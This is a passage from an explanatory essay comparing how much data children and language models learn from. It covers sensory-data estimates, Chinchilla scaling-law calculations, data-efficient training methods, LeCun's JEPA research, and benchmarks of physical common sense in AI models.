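The 15-fold figure is the fairer of the last two, because Koch and colleagues measured information rather than storage, and the text should be measured the same way. Neither figure is precise. If a leading model trains on 100 trillion tokens, as Patel's range allows, the child's lead falls to between 1.5-fold and 6-fold. Byrnes added in the comments on the post that leading models also train on images, which the comparison leaves out.

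At the corrected rate, a child receives about 86 terabytes by age four, close to LeCun's revised figure. The two sides now roughly agree on the number of bytes but still disagree about how much can be learned from each one.

### Why the unit matters

Even for one eye, the estimate depends on where the signal is measured. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* starts with the 130 million light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye. At ten signals a second each, they produce about 160 megabytes a second, or 153 petabytes over 30 years, including time asleep. The million fibres leaving that eye carry little more than one megabyte a second, because the retina discards or summarises most of the signal.

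Tokens are no better as a unit. By Patel's estimate for the senses, models get far more tokens than a child does, while by the LessWrong post's estimate, a child's experience plausibly matches or exceeds the largest text collections. The estimates can differ this much because a visual token has no standard size. If a model splits one picture a second into 256 tokens, 18 years of waking life come to about 100 billion tokens. At ten pictures a second and 1,000 tokens per picture, the total is nearly 4 trillion. To reach 40 trillion by age 12, the model would have to use 200,000 tokens per second.

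Children get very few labelled examples. The camera on Sam's head recorded 37,500 utterances in about 1% of his waking hours, which suggests a total of nearly 4 million over 19 months, but only some of those named a thing he was looking at. Comparing labelled examples is mostly relevant to older image-recognition networks, since language models are also pretrained without human labels.

Networks compare worst with people when data is counted in episodes, meaning separate attempts at a task. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first imitated 971,000 human games, which is about 18 years of play. It then played against itself for an estimated 13,300 years, according to the LessWrong post. A person can become competitive in less than a year. That person brings years of other experience to the game, but none of it involves StarCraft.

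### Redundancy

Most of what the eye receives could be predicted from the moment before. A child who looks around a kitchen for a minute sees nearly the same thing throughout, and will see it again the next morning. The corrected rate accounts for the retina removing some of this repetition, but not for repetition over minutes and days. If more than about 93% of the remaining visual signal is predictable, the child's 15-fold lead over text disappears.

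Text is much denser than video. The sentence "Cups fall when people let go of them" fits in 60 bytes, while a video of one cup falling may take millions. Fridman raised the density of text with LeCun in the 2024 interview and suggested that people have compressed so much of their knowledge into language that a model might be able to reconstruct the physical world from it. LeCun answered that language is only a rough description of people's mental models and that intelligence has to be grounded in some reality, though it could be a simulated one.

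He also thinks redundancy is useful. In his written version of the calculation, reproduced in *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), he says it is exactly what self-supervised learning needs. Random noise is completely unpredictable, so it contains as much information per byte as possible, but a network can learn nothing from it. A falling cup, by contrast, is predictable because it follows a rule, and a network that learns to predict the fall has learned something about the rule.

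This is a good argument for training on video, but it also makes the byte count less impressive. A child may learn a lot from seeing the first few hundred objects fall and hardly anything from the next few thousand, although each fall adds the same number of bytes. The byte count is therefore closer to an upper limit on what a child could learn from than to a measure of what the child has used.

### What LeCun concludes

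LeCun has estimated both that a child takes in 57 times as much data as a language model and that the two amounts are about equal. From both estimates he concluded that machines must learn from something like video as well as text. He does not argue that they should learn from less data. In the Big Technology Podcast interview, he says that children grasp gravity with a "surprisingly small amount of data", but also that a four-year-old has taken in 10¹⁴ bytes. These statements are compatible because those bytes correspond to 16,000 hours of video, about as much as people upload to YouTube in half an hour. He estimates that a nine-month-old has seen a tenth as many bytes as a four-year-old and already knows most of intuitive physics. He thinks that data is plentiful and that engineers lack a method that learns from it as well as a baby does.

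The same figures reappeared in November 2026, when IT之家 reported them from a video clip of an interview shared on X. It described the interview as recent but did not name the programme or give its date, so the original is hard to identify. The report contains no new estimate, because the arithmetic matches what LeCun said in March 2025.

LeCun argues that text leaves out what matters because people seldom write down how objects move, and words could not fully capture it if they did. Equal numbers of bytes do not show this. Anyone who accepts his count can say that a child needs few words, but not that a child needs few observations.

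### People who cannot see or hear

Byrnes and Patel both argue that the enormous flow of visual data does not explain human intelligence, because people without it are not much less capable. Byrnes writes that people born blind, and deafblind people, are as competent as others except where the missing sense is directly relevant. Neither he nor Patel cites a study, but developmental psychologists have examined parts of the claim.

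Research on blindness largely supports this claim. In 1981 Barbara Landau, Henry Gleitman and Elizabeth Spelke tested a two-and-a-half-year-old girl who had been blind since birth. After they led her from one object in a room to each of the others, she could find her own way between those other objects, along routes she had never walked. She was applying common sense about space to a new situation without any visual data. Blind children also learn to talk at close to the usual age.

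But blind children are late in some other ways. Selma Fraiberg followed a small group of blind infants in the 1960s and 1970s and found that they usually did not reach for a noisy toy until near the end of their first year. At about five months, sighted babies reach for things they see. The blind infants also crawled and walked late. So sight seems to speed up early learning about objects without being necessary for it.

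The evidence from deafblind people is much weaker. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. At LeCun's revised rate, her eyes had already sent her brain about 40 terabytes by then. Few people are completely deaf and blind from birth. The causes of deafblindness from birth, such as rubella during pregnancy, often also affect the brain, so it is hard to isolate the effect of missing sight and hearing.

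Patel also argues that deaf people manage with far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. That is doubtful for children who grow up with sign language, since signing conveys ideas about as fast as speech. In 1995 Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal found that deaf children from hearing families, who tend to miss out on conversation, were often years late in understanding that another person can hold a false belief. Later studies found no such delay in deaf children whose parents were fluent signers. A shortage of conversation seems to harm children's understanding of other people more than deafness itself.

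### Touch, company and choice

Defenders of the byte count can reply that a blind child still has touch, hearing, balance and a sense of where the limbs are. LeCun says in passing that the child's data could come through touch instead of vision. Nobody has measured well how much data these other senses supply. By the LessWrong post's guess, they might double the total, which would give a blind 12-year-old 300 terabytes. Byrnes thinks, without having checked, that vision supplies more than 99% of sensory data. If so, the other senses supply about 3 terabytes at most, less than a sixth of the compressed text, and a blind child reaches normal intelligence with less data than a language model gets.

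Other replies concern the quality of the data. Frank suggests that social interaction may help, since adults simplify what they say and respond to the child, whereas a model is pretrained on text written for other people. In a later experiment, he found no advantage in training GPT-2 on conversations with children. But GPT-2 learned only from transcripts and never took part in a conversation, so the experiment didn't test the effect of interaction.

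Children also choose much of their own experience. LeCun and Manyika discuss infants of about eight months who throw one toy after another from a high chair and watch each one fall. A helium balloon fascinates them because it breaks the rule they have just learned. LeCun describes this as a form of curiosity in which a learner tries actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A child may learn as much from one well-chosen observation as from hours of passive watching.

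A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein supports this idea. They raised kittens in the dark except for sessions in a kind of carousel, where one kitten walked around while a harness and levers moved a second kitten, riding in a basket, through the same motions. The two groups received nearly the same visual data, but only the kittens that had controlled their own movements learned to use it to avoid a visible drop and to put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface.

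Blind children also choose what to explore, so this reply explains their success better than touch alone does. It also makes the comparison with language models harder, because most of a model's training data comes from choices people made. A commenter on the LessWrong post expects models to train more on their own attempts, as they already do in reinforcement learning, and predicts that they will then need less data.

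Byrnes has a further objection that holds even if a childhood contains more data than any text collection. He argues that no known learning program would drive as well as a person after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving lessons. The post's author agrees that some ideas are missing, especially about how to train world models, but attributes part of the difference to size, since the network in a car has far fewer parameters than a brain has connections.

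## Whether larger models can close the gap: the scaling-law debate of 2025 and 2026

Large networks usually need less data than small ones to reach the same loss, and the human brain has more connections than any known language model has parameters. If this difference in size explained human data efficiency, engineers could match it by building bigger models. Researchers can use scaling laws to estimate how much data extra parameters can replace.

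### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, recounts that they fitted their formulas to more than 400 trained models. They then tested the result with Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Trained on more text with the same amount of computation, Chinchilla did better. The formula is

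L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

L is the loss on new text, N is now the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will write next. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from the limited training text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E as 1.69, A as 406.4, B as 410.7, a as 0.34 and b as 0.28.

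Because b is small, doubling the text reduces the data term by only 18%, and halving that term takes about 12 times as much text. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the parameter term is 0.175 and the data term 0.084, so the predicted loss is 1.95.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the original data from one of the paper's figures and found that these constants did not fit it well. Their corrected values are 1.82 for E, 482 for A, 2,085 for B, 0.348 for a and 0.366 for b.

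### What unlimited parameters would save

Patel used the formula in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay of June 2026 to argue that size cannot explain human data efficiency. He wrote that even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed for a given loss by a factor of only about 10. He omitted the derivation, which is short.

The computation used in training is roughly proportional to N × D. A developer can therefore make a model 1% larger and its training text 1% smaller at no extra cost, which lowers the parameter term by about a per cent of itself and raises the data term by about b per cent. In a *compute-optimal* model, one that gets the lowest loss from a given amount of computation, no such exchange helps. The two changes must cancel:

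a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ.

The parameter term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ.

With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears. The data term can then grow to fill the space without raising the loss, so a smaller amount of text, D′, is enough:

B/D′ᵇ = (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ, which gives D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

The original constants give a saving of 8.5 times, close to Patel's round figure. The corrected ones give 7.1.

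The saving is larger for a small model trained on far more text than is optimal, because most of its excess loss comes from its size. Companies often build such models because they are cheap to run. The same reasoning applies to them, with the actual ratio of the parameter term to the data term in place of b/a.

| Starting model | Saving with original constants | Saving with corrected constants |
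|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal, any size | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 55 times | 170 times |
| 5 trillion parameters, 100 trillion tokens | 3 times | 8 times |

The last row uses Patel's estimate of the size of leading models and a figure within his range for their data. These models have the least to gain from being made larger, because they are already so large that their size barely limits their performance. Patel thinks people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than models, and every entry in the table falls below that range. He concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

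### What the calculation leaves out

The formula was fitted to models with at most about 16 billion parameters, all of one type, so any claim about a model with infinitely many parameters is a very long extrapolation. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the formula also assumes every training token is new, so it does not cover models trained on the same text several times.

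Patel's algebra also requires the parameter and data terms to be separate, so that one can vanish without affecting the other. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that this form fits poorly when data is scarce and computation plentiful, which is the situation Patel asks about, and that a law in which the terms interact fits better. A different law would give a different saving, which could be smaller or larger.

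Scaling laws can also change with the training method. Based on its 2020 law, OpenAI advised developers to put more of their computation into model size than DeepMind recommended two years later. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero argue in *Semantic Tube Prediction* that these laws describe typical training, not the best possible training. The Chinchilla formula therefore sets no upper limit on what networks can learn from a given amount of text.

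A more basic difficulty is that the saving and the gap are measured differently. The formula gives the saving for models with equal loss, whereas the claim that people are a million times more efficient is about learners with roughly equal competence. People are poor at predicting the next token, and the LessWrong post on the efficiency gap notes that language models had already overtaken them by 2022. No amount of reading would bring a person's loss down to that of a leading model, so people are the worse learners by that measure, even though they have the common sense to know what happens to a glass pushed off a table.

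Loss is also an average over all the text in a test. Most of that text is ordinary, so unusual everyday situations, where common sense is needed most, hardly affect the average. A model's loss could fall almost to E while the model still failed in those situations. The model could also learn to handle them with little visible change in its loss.

Patel's calculation is therefore good evidence that adding parameters to models trained with the 2022 method will not let them learn from only as much text as a person encounters. It does not show that networks in general need far more data than people, and it is not direct evidence about whether they can acquire common sense.

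### The brain as a very large network

The LessWrong post makes the strongest case for size. It puts the human brain at about 150 trillion connections, and Claude Mythos, one of the largest known models, at a rumoured 10 trillion parameters. If one connection counts as one parameter, the brain is 15 times larger. The post argues that a short life limits the data a brain can learn from, while a larger brain mainly needs more energy. Evolution would then have favoured very many connections trained on little data, whereas companies choose fewer parameters and more data when computation is the main expense.

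This is a reasonable explanation of why brains are large, but the Chinchilla formula does not support it as an explanation of human data efficiency. The formula predicts a loss of about 3.5 for a network with 150 trillion parameters trained on the 280 million tokens a person encounters by age 18. A compute-optimal model would reach the same loss with 2.4 billion tokens and about 90 million parameters, fewer than the smallest version of GPT-2 has. A child also learns from the senses, which the formula ignores. But if the brain follows any law of this kind, its constants must be very different.

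Byrnes replied to the post that the story of the brain as an enormous language model "hangs together" but is probably wrong. He lists several differences unrelated to size. The brain keeps learning throughout life, plans with a learned model of the world, and in his view does not learn by true imitation, as a language model does from text. The repeated circuits of the cortex also look nothing like the layers of a transformer. Equating a connection with a parameter is only a convention. The post cites a simulation in which imitating a single brain cell took an artificial network of five to eight layers, which would raise the brain's equivalent parameter count further, but it adds that much of that complexity may serve no purpose.

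In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024) accepts that ordinary training would waste a brain-sized network. Gwern suggests instead training a model with trillions of parameters on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset, and changing the parameters by an unusually large amount at each step. Ordinary training tends to settle on the first solution that fits the data, which often includes much memorised detail. Large steps might "catapult" the network out of such solutions and into one that handles new cases well.

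The proposal draws on *grokking*, in which small networks first memorise their training examples and then, after much more training, abruptly begin to get new ones right. The proposal would explain why people remember so little of what they read and yet generalise well. If it is right, such a model would do badly until near the end of training, so a company watching the model's loss might give up too soon. Gwern suggests testing the idea on arithmetic and on classifying small images, including examples designed to fool networks. He labels the idea "unlikely" to be correct but rates its importance 10 out of 10.

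### Reading the same text many times

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most closely related experimental evidence. The Stanford group trained networks on 200 million tokens of web text, about as many as Patel thinks a person encounters by adulthood, and asked how low the loss could go if computation were unlimited.

The obvious approach is to train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as the same amount of fresh text. With many more passes, however, networks *overfit*, meaning they learn accidental details of the training text and get worse on new text. Too many parameters also caused overfitting in Kim's experiments, where a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

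Kim and colleagues reduced overfitting with *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so that only connections the data keeps supporting stay strong. The best setting for their largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily as networks grew, following the formula

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters. The exponent is three times Chinchilla's, so the constants do depend heavily on the training method. But the formula also implies that the network with 1.4 billion parameters was already within 0.04 of the best loss that an infinitely large one could reach. This supports Patel's view of size better than his own calculation does, because it comes from a method designed for scarce data. It also gives no sign of the sudden improvement that Gwern hopes for. Kim's largest network had 7 parameters for each token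 of text, though, while a brain has about 500,000 connections for each token a person reads or hears, so it is a weak test of Gwern's idea.

The group got a larger improvement from *ensembles*, which they made by training several networks on the same text from different random starting points and combining their predictions. Three networks of 300 million parameters together did better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. One explanation is that each network picks up different useful patterns. Kim and colleagues estimate that, with an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size, their method would need 5.17 times less data than the standard one.

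Training eight networks for 16 passes each over the text takes 128 times as much computation as training one network of the same size for a single pass. Running eight networks also takes more computation than running one, although the group trained one small network to imitate all eight and kept 83% of the benefit. In a separate experiment on mathematical text, training an ensemble with several passes over 4 billion tokens gave better results than ordinary training on 73 billion.

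The best number of passes over the training data depends on the size of the network. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a network of 35 million parameters did better with 36 passes over text derived from Wikipedia than with 24, but 24 worked better for one of 80 million. Lovelace and colleagues add a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula and find that, beyond a certain number of passes, it is better to use the computation for a larger model. Strong weight decay reduced this penalty by about 70%.

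If Kim's roughly fivefold saving multiplied the 8.5-fold saving from unlimited parameters, the total would be about 44-fold, but nobody has shown that the two combine this way. Byrnes also questions whether rereading belongs in a comparison with people. A person going over a memory is not paying attention to the world, so replay takes the place of new data, whereas a company can buy more chips and do both. Rereading matters more for the practical ceiling, which depends only on whether the supply of text will last.

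### Rewriting the text and inventing patterns

A company can have a model rewrite its text instead of training on the same text again. The LessWrong post describes *synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, which Zitong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025. They found pairs of related documents in a collection, trained a model to write the second document from the first, and used it to produce new documents on the same subjects. Ordinary training handles each document separately, so it misses much of what related documents have in common. Models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, trained partly on the new documents for up to a trillion tokens, improved at answering questions by up to about 60% as much as models given 20 times as much fresh text. The method requires computation to match the documents, train the writing model and generate the new text.

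Other researchers use *pre-pretraining*, in which a network learns to predict meaningless artificial patterns before it trains on ordinary text. It might learn to match nested brackets, for example, which resemble the nested clauses of a sentence. This is similar to Zador's account of evolution because it gives the network a prior before its main learning begins.

Training first on artificial data brings real but modest gains. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) reviews earlier work in which a model with a billion parameters reached the same loss with 33% fewer tokens after learning a bracket language, and in which other artificial data reduced the text needed to 55–86% of the original amount. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a simple rule. Each sequence followed a different rule, which the network had to work out as it went along. After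 about 160 million tokens of this training, the network learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Its final *perplexity*, a measure derived from loss, was up to 6% lower, which corresponds to a reduction in loss of about 0.06. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) notes that most earlier tests stopped at about a billion parameters. It concludes that the benefit of training on artificial data first persists in larger models, but does not come from a head start in grammar.

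Lee and colleagues found that a preliminary phase of training on artificial patterns worked better than one on ten times as many tokens of ordinary web text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) makes a stricter comparison by keeping total computation equal. Ordinary text then did as well as artificial patterns or better, even when the network had only 100 million tokens of text and was trained on them repeatedly. Artificial patterns helped when text was scarce and training on them was extra computation. They may therefore be useful to a company that has run out of text, but they have not yet made learning from text dramatically more efficient.

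### A network that invents its own exercises

The most radical version uses no natural data for training. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (September 2026), Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues at Tel Aviv University and Stanford started with two untrained networks. A generator wrote short programs in a very simple programming language that can in principle produce any computable sequence, and a learner tried to predict the programs' output.

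The researchers rewarded the generator for programs that pushed the learner's parameters further in the direction they had recently been moving, which suggests that the learner is building on something learnable. They had first considered rewarding sequences that were hard to predict, but useless random noise would also have earned that reward. By round 512 the generator had written programs that produced the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Random programs would have been expected to take more than 53,000 rounds.

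The researchers then tested the learner on real text, images, speech, music, computer code and DNA, none of which it had trained on. Its predictions improved steadily with more computation. It could also learn new tasks from examples in its input, such as reversing a string of characters. When adding two numbers, it first guessed common values, then copied numbers it had seen. After about four examples it added the lower half of the binary digits correctly, and after eight the upper half as well.

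To explain this, Cowsik and colleagues divide the data term of the Chinchilla formula in two:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Kᵇ + C/Uᶜ.

Here K is knowledge of the particular world that produced the data, and U is general patterns that occur in many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting. Training on invented programs increases U but leaves K at zero. In a statement reported in Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026), the university stresses that the method cannot teach a model facts about the real world.

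If the division is right, some of the trillions of tokens in ordinary pretraining teach general patterns that computation could supply instead. The researchers did not measure how much less text a model would need after such training, so the number of these tokens is unknown. They used networks with fewer than 25 million parameters, and they chose the training settings using text and DNA, but did not train the networks on either. Common sense also needs both general lessons, such as to look for hidden rules, and facts about our world, such as that cups fall and water spills.

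### LeCun's October 2026 study

LeCun thinks the main problem is what networks are trained to do. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. According to The Next Web, a JEPA predicts a more abstract representation of a scene, which leaves out unpredictable details, instead of predicting every detail.

On 29 October 2026 he published a test of this idea with a colleague at Brown University, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026). The paper starts from the observation that networks trained separately on text and on images represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they get larger. If one network represents two scenes as similar, the other tends to do so too.

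A JEPA learns to give similar lists of numbers to two "views" of the same thing, much as the network trained on Sam's recordings did for frames and sentences. A second part of the loss prevents it from giving everything the same list. Balestriero and LeCun argue that the choice of views is decisive. Two people's captions of one photograph share the scene but not the wording, so the network has to learn about the scene. If the views are instead copies of one caption with different words hidden, they also share the wording, and the network wastes some of its capacity on it. They show that next-token prediction has a similar structure, in which the two views are the beginning of a document and its continuation. These share the author's style as well as the subject.

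Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, in an idealised world, an image network and a text network trained on separate data learn the same arrangement, except for a rotation, if their views connect the same states of the world. The proof assumes that each picture or sentence fully determines the scene it shows, which is not true of real captions, and they acknowledge that none of their experiments meets all the theorem's conditions.

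The main experiment used 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, the researchers took the ten others whose captions a text network placed nearest to its caption, and the ten that DINOv2, a network trained only on images, placed nearest to the picture itself. The score is the average share of pictures that appear in both sets, and chance would give about 0.01.

| Text network | Parameters | Score |
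|---|---|---|
| JEPA with different descriptions of one picture | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5, a language model | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama 3, a language model | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts as the JEPA | 109 million | 0.111 |
| JEPA with altered copies of one text | 109 million | 0.088 |

So a network 660 times smaller than Qwen2.5 agreed more closely with the image network. Good views also reduced the amount of training data needed. The JEPA scored 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, and next-token prediction scored about the same after 900 million, 42 times as many. The paper's summary uses this figure, but each JEPA sample contained three texts, so next-token prediction used only 14 times as many tokens. The researchers also did not test the next-token network earlier in training, so it may have reached its score with fewer samples.

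A larger weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the method requires knowing which texts describe the same picture. For the web images, a captioning program with access to the pictures wrote two of the three texts. When the researchers replaced these with a paraphrase written from the original text alone, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060 in a smaller run. Much of the advantage over large language models therefore came from a program already trained to connect pictures with words. The comparison with next-token prediction on the same texts is fairer, though the researchers tuned the training settings only for the JEPA with good views.

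*Platonic Reasoning* (November 2026), a paper on the same theme, partly answers this objection. It describes an automatic search for good views and reports that a 109-million-parameter JEPA trained only on Wikipedia aligned more closely with DINOv2 than any language model tested, including one with 284 billion parameters. However, the search uses alignment scores to choose among ways of making views, so information from outside the text can still influence the result.

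The score itself may be unreliable. *Back Into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds that this kind of agreement, usually measured on about a thousand items, drops substantially when measured on millions, and that the remaining agreement is mostly a coarse similarity of meaning. Even the best network in the table shared fewer than two neighbours in ten with DINOv2.

The French technology site Numerama asked whether LeCun now had proof that size does not make a model good, and *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) quotes an enthusiast who declared that LeCun had been right. The study gives good evidence that a different training task can extract some kinds of knowledge from text with much less data, which no one could have learned from the Chinchilla formula. But sorting captions the way an image network sorts pictures is far from knowing what to do when a table will not fit through a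 door. The best JEPA also processed 116 billion tokens, about 400 times as many as a person encounters by adulthood.

### How much text is left

Data efficiency becomes urgent for companies only if text runs out. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year. If both rates lasted ten years, there would be about a third more text and a million times more computation.

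Estimates of the total supply of usable text differ greatly. LeCun's figure of 20 to 30 trillion tokens, reported by IT之家, would mean the supply is already exhausted, because the largest disclosed training collections hold more than that. A more careful study, by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI in 2024, put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a likely range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They expected models to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Their figure is higher partly because it allows for training on good text several times. It is still the best-known research estimate, although it is more than two years old and does not count private messages or newly generated data.

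On that estimate, a company that uses 40 trillion tokens could increase its supply about sevenfold. This would reduce the data term in the original Chinchilla formula by about 42%. With all 300 trillion tokens and unlimited parameters, the loss would be 1.73, very close to the floor of 1.69. The formula therefore predicts that the supply of text would not be a practical limit on reducing loss. If common sense has a practical ceiling, it must come from what the text leaves out or from rare situations that barely affect the average loss.

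Some investors are funding work on data efficiency anyway. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million to build systems that learn from far less data, perhaps with new loss functions or without the usual method of adjusting parameters. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, was seeking $500 million to $1 billion for the more modest goal of using 100 times less data. Even a 100-fold saving would be far larger than the 5.17-fold saving that Kim and colleagues estimated for unlimited computation.

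## Physical common sense: animal tests, driving and robots, 2024 to 2026

All these methods try to get more out of text, but language models already do well on most written tests of common sense. Critics of scaling now argue mostly from the physical world, where a machine has to see its surroundings and act. If adding data of the same kind cannot produce common sense, the failure should be easiest to find there.

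### Animal experiments in a simulated arena

Several of the researchers who wrote the 2020 paper on animal common sense had already built a test for machines. Animal-AI, released in 2019, is a simulated square arena, 40 times as wide as the agent that moves around in it. The agent sees the arena from where it stands and has to collect green and yellow balls, which stand for food, while avoiding red ones. It loses a little reward every moment. Ramps, tunnels, transparent walls and movable blocks let researchers recreate many classic laboratory experiments. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which the agent cannot move while a green ball drops behind a wall, and then has to find the ball.

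The original test has 300 experiments with three versions each, for a total of 900 tasks. They are arranged in ten levels that get roughly harder. Level 1 only requires going to the food. In level 5 the food may be on a high ledge, and the agent has to push a block to knock the food down. In level 7 the lights go out from time to time, so the agent has to keep track of things it can no longer see. Level 10 requires using a tool. More than 60 entrants competed in 2019 without seeing the tasks beforehand, so they could not train their programs on them.

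In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please* (2024), Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues gave 40 of the tasks, four from each level, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared the models with 59 children aged 6 to 10 and the ten best competition programs on the same tasks. A model received a picture of the arena, wrote a command such as "turn right 90 degrees" or "go forward ten steps", and received a new picture. Each model tried every task three times.

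The children did better than the models at every level. The models passed some of the tasks in levels 1 and 2, which involve reaching food and choosing the more valuable piece. They had occasional successes in levels 5, 6 and 8 and did very badly in levels 4, 9 and 10. They never beat the competition programs, although both groups did about equally poorly in levels 3, 8, 9 and 10. Many children also struggled with some of the hardest levels. In levels 4, 5, 9 and 10, the middle half of the children's scores extended down to the models' scores.

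The comparison was unfair to the models in several ways. Children could steer continuously, but a model got no visual input while it carried out a command, so it could turn all the way around and miss food beside it. Models often lined up almost correctly with a ball and walked just past it. They could send at most 30 commands per task and began each task with no memory of the previous ones, whereas the children could learn from one task to the next. The test therefore measured how well the models handled the controls as well as their common sense. But trouble with the controls doesn't fully explain the results, because the same controls were enough for some of the easy tasks.

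The children had also watched a two-minute introductory video, so Mecattaf and colleagues showed the models a worked example, with pictures, before the first three levels. GPT-4o improved in levels 2 and 3 and reached the lower end of the children's range in level 3. Gemini got worse in both, and overall the example made little difference. In-context learning works much better with text.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of these 40 tasks with newer models, so the best-known result is more than two years old. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), a test of active vision, included 85 questions, some of which require scanning a whole picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, even at their highest effort settings. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% without the picture, so having it helped only a little. Low scores from that period may not last,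 since GPT-5.5 also did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra did well on it a few months later.

### Do video models expect objects to persist?

Researchers can show possible and impossible events to a network that predicts video, as Baillargeon and her colleagues did with infants. They measure its "surprise" as the difference between what it predicted and what happened next. The network gets a pair right if the impossible video produces more surprise than the matching possible one, so random guessing would score 50%.

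LeCun's group at Meta developed V-JEPA, the video version of his JEPA. Part of each training video is hidden, and the network predicts an abstract representation of that part instead of its pixels. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA on IntPhys, which pairs simple animated scenes that are physically possible with ones in which an object vanishes, changes shape or jumps. V-JEPA got 98% of the pairs right without being trained for the task.

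A version of the network trained on only 128 hours of online tutorials, such as cookery videos, still scored above 70% on every property that IntPhys covers. However, the group kept total training equivalent to 30 years of video, so the network went over those 128 hours about 2,000 times. The choice of video also mattered. A network trained only on short clips of hand movements, such as someone throwing or uncovering something, did little better than chance.

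Garrido and colleagues concluded that a network does not need built-in core knowledge to understand basic physics. Newborn chicks may start life expecting hidden objects to persist, but on this evidence a machine could learn that expectation. V-JEPA was much weaker on interactions between objects. In a second set of videos, it did no better than an untrained network at detecting when one object passed through another or when a collision was physically impossible.

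A few months later, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues published a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (2025). Its scenes look realistic, objects stay hidden for longer, and the camera often moves. Each scene has four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either changes course or continues straight. Each course is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so neither the brick nor the ball's path alone shows whether what happens is possible.

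| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Cosmos, which predicts compressed video | 85.4% | 49.4% |

The human score comes from a majority vote among three people, so an individual would probably score somewhat lower. The models' scores are also inflated, because Bordes and colleagues reported the best of about a dozen settings for most of them. The gap is still very large. V-JEPA had apparently learned how objects behave in simple cartoons with a fixed camera, and this knowledge did not carry over to a realistic room.

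Limited memory may be part of the problem. V-JEPA usually processes three or four seconds of video at a time, but an IntPhys 2 video lasts about ten. To cover the whole event, the network has to sample frames at a low rate, which captures less of the motion. A network that has lost track of an object cannot detect a violation when the object fails to reappear, however many videos it was trained on.

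The surprise test may also miss knowledge that a network has. Some researchers instead train a *probe*, a small program that judges videos from the network's internal activity. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes of every video model got between about 55% and 68% of IntPhys 2 videos right, better than the surprise scores but far below people. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that the type of probe greatly affects the score. V-JEPA 2 scored 41 with the simplest probe and 78 with one that follows changes over time, on a scale that does not seem comparable with the other scores. The score fell by 61 points when the second probe received only one frame, so the information was in the motion. But a trained probe, like the classifier in the chick experiments, has seen labelled examples, in this case of impossible events, so it may itself have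 learned part of the task.

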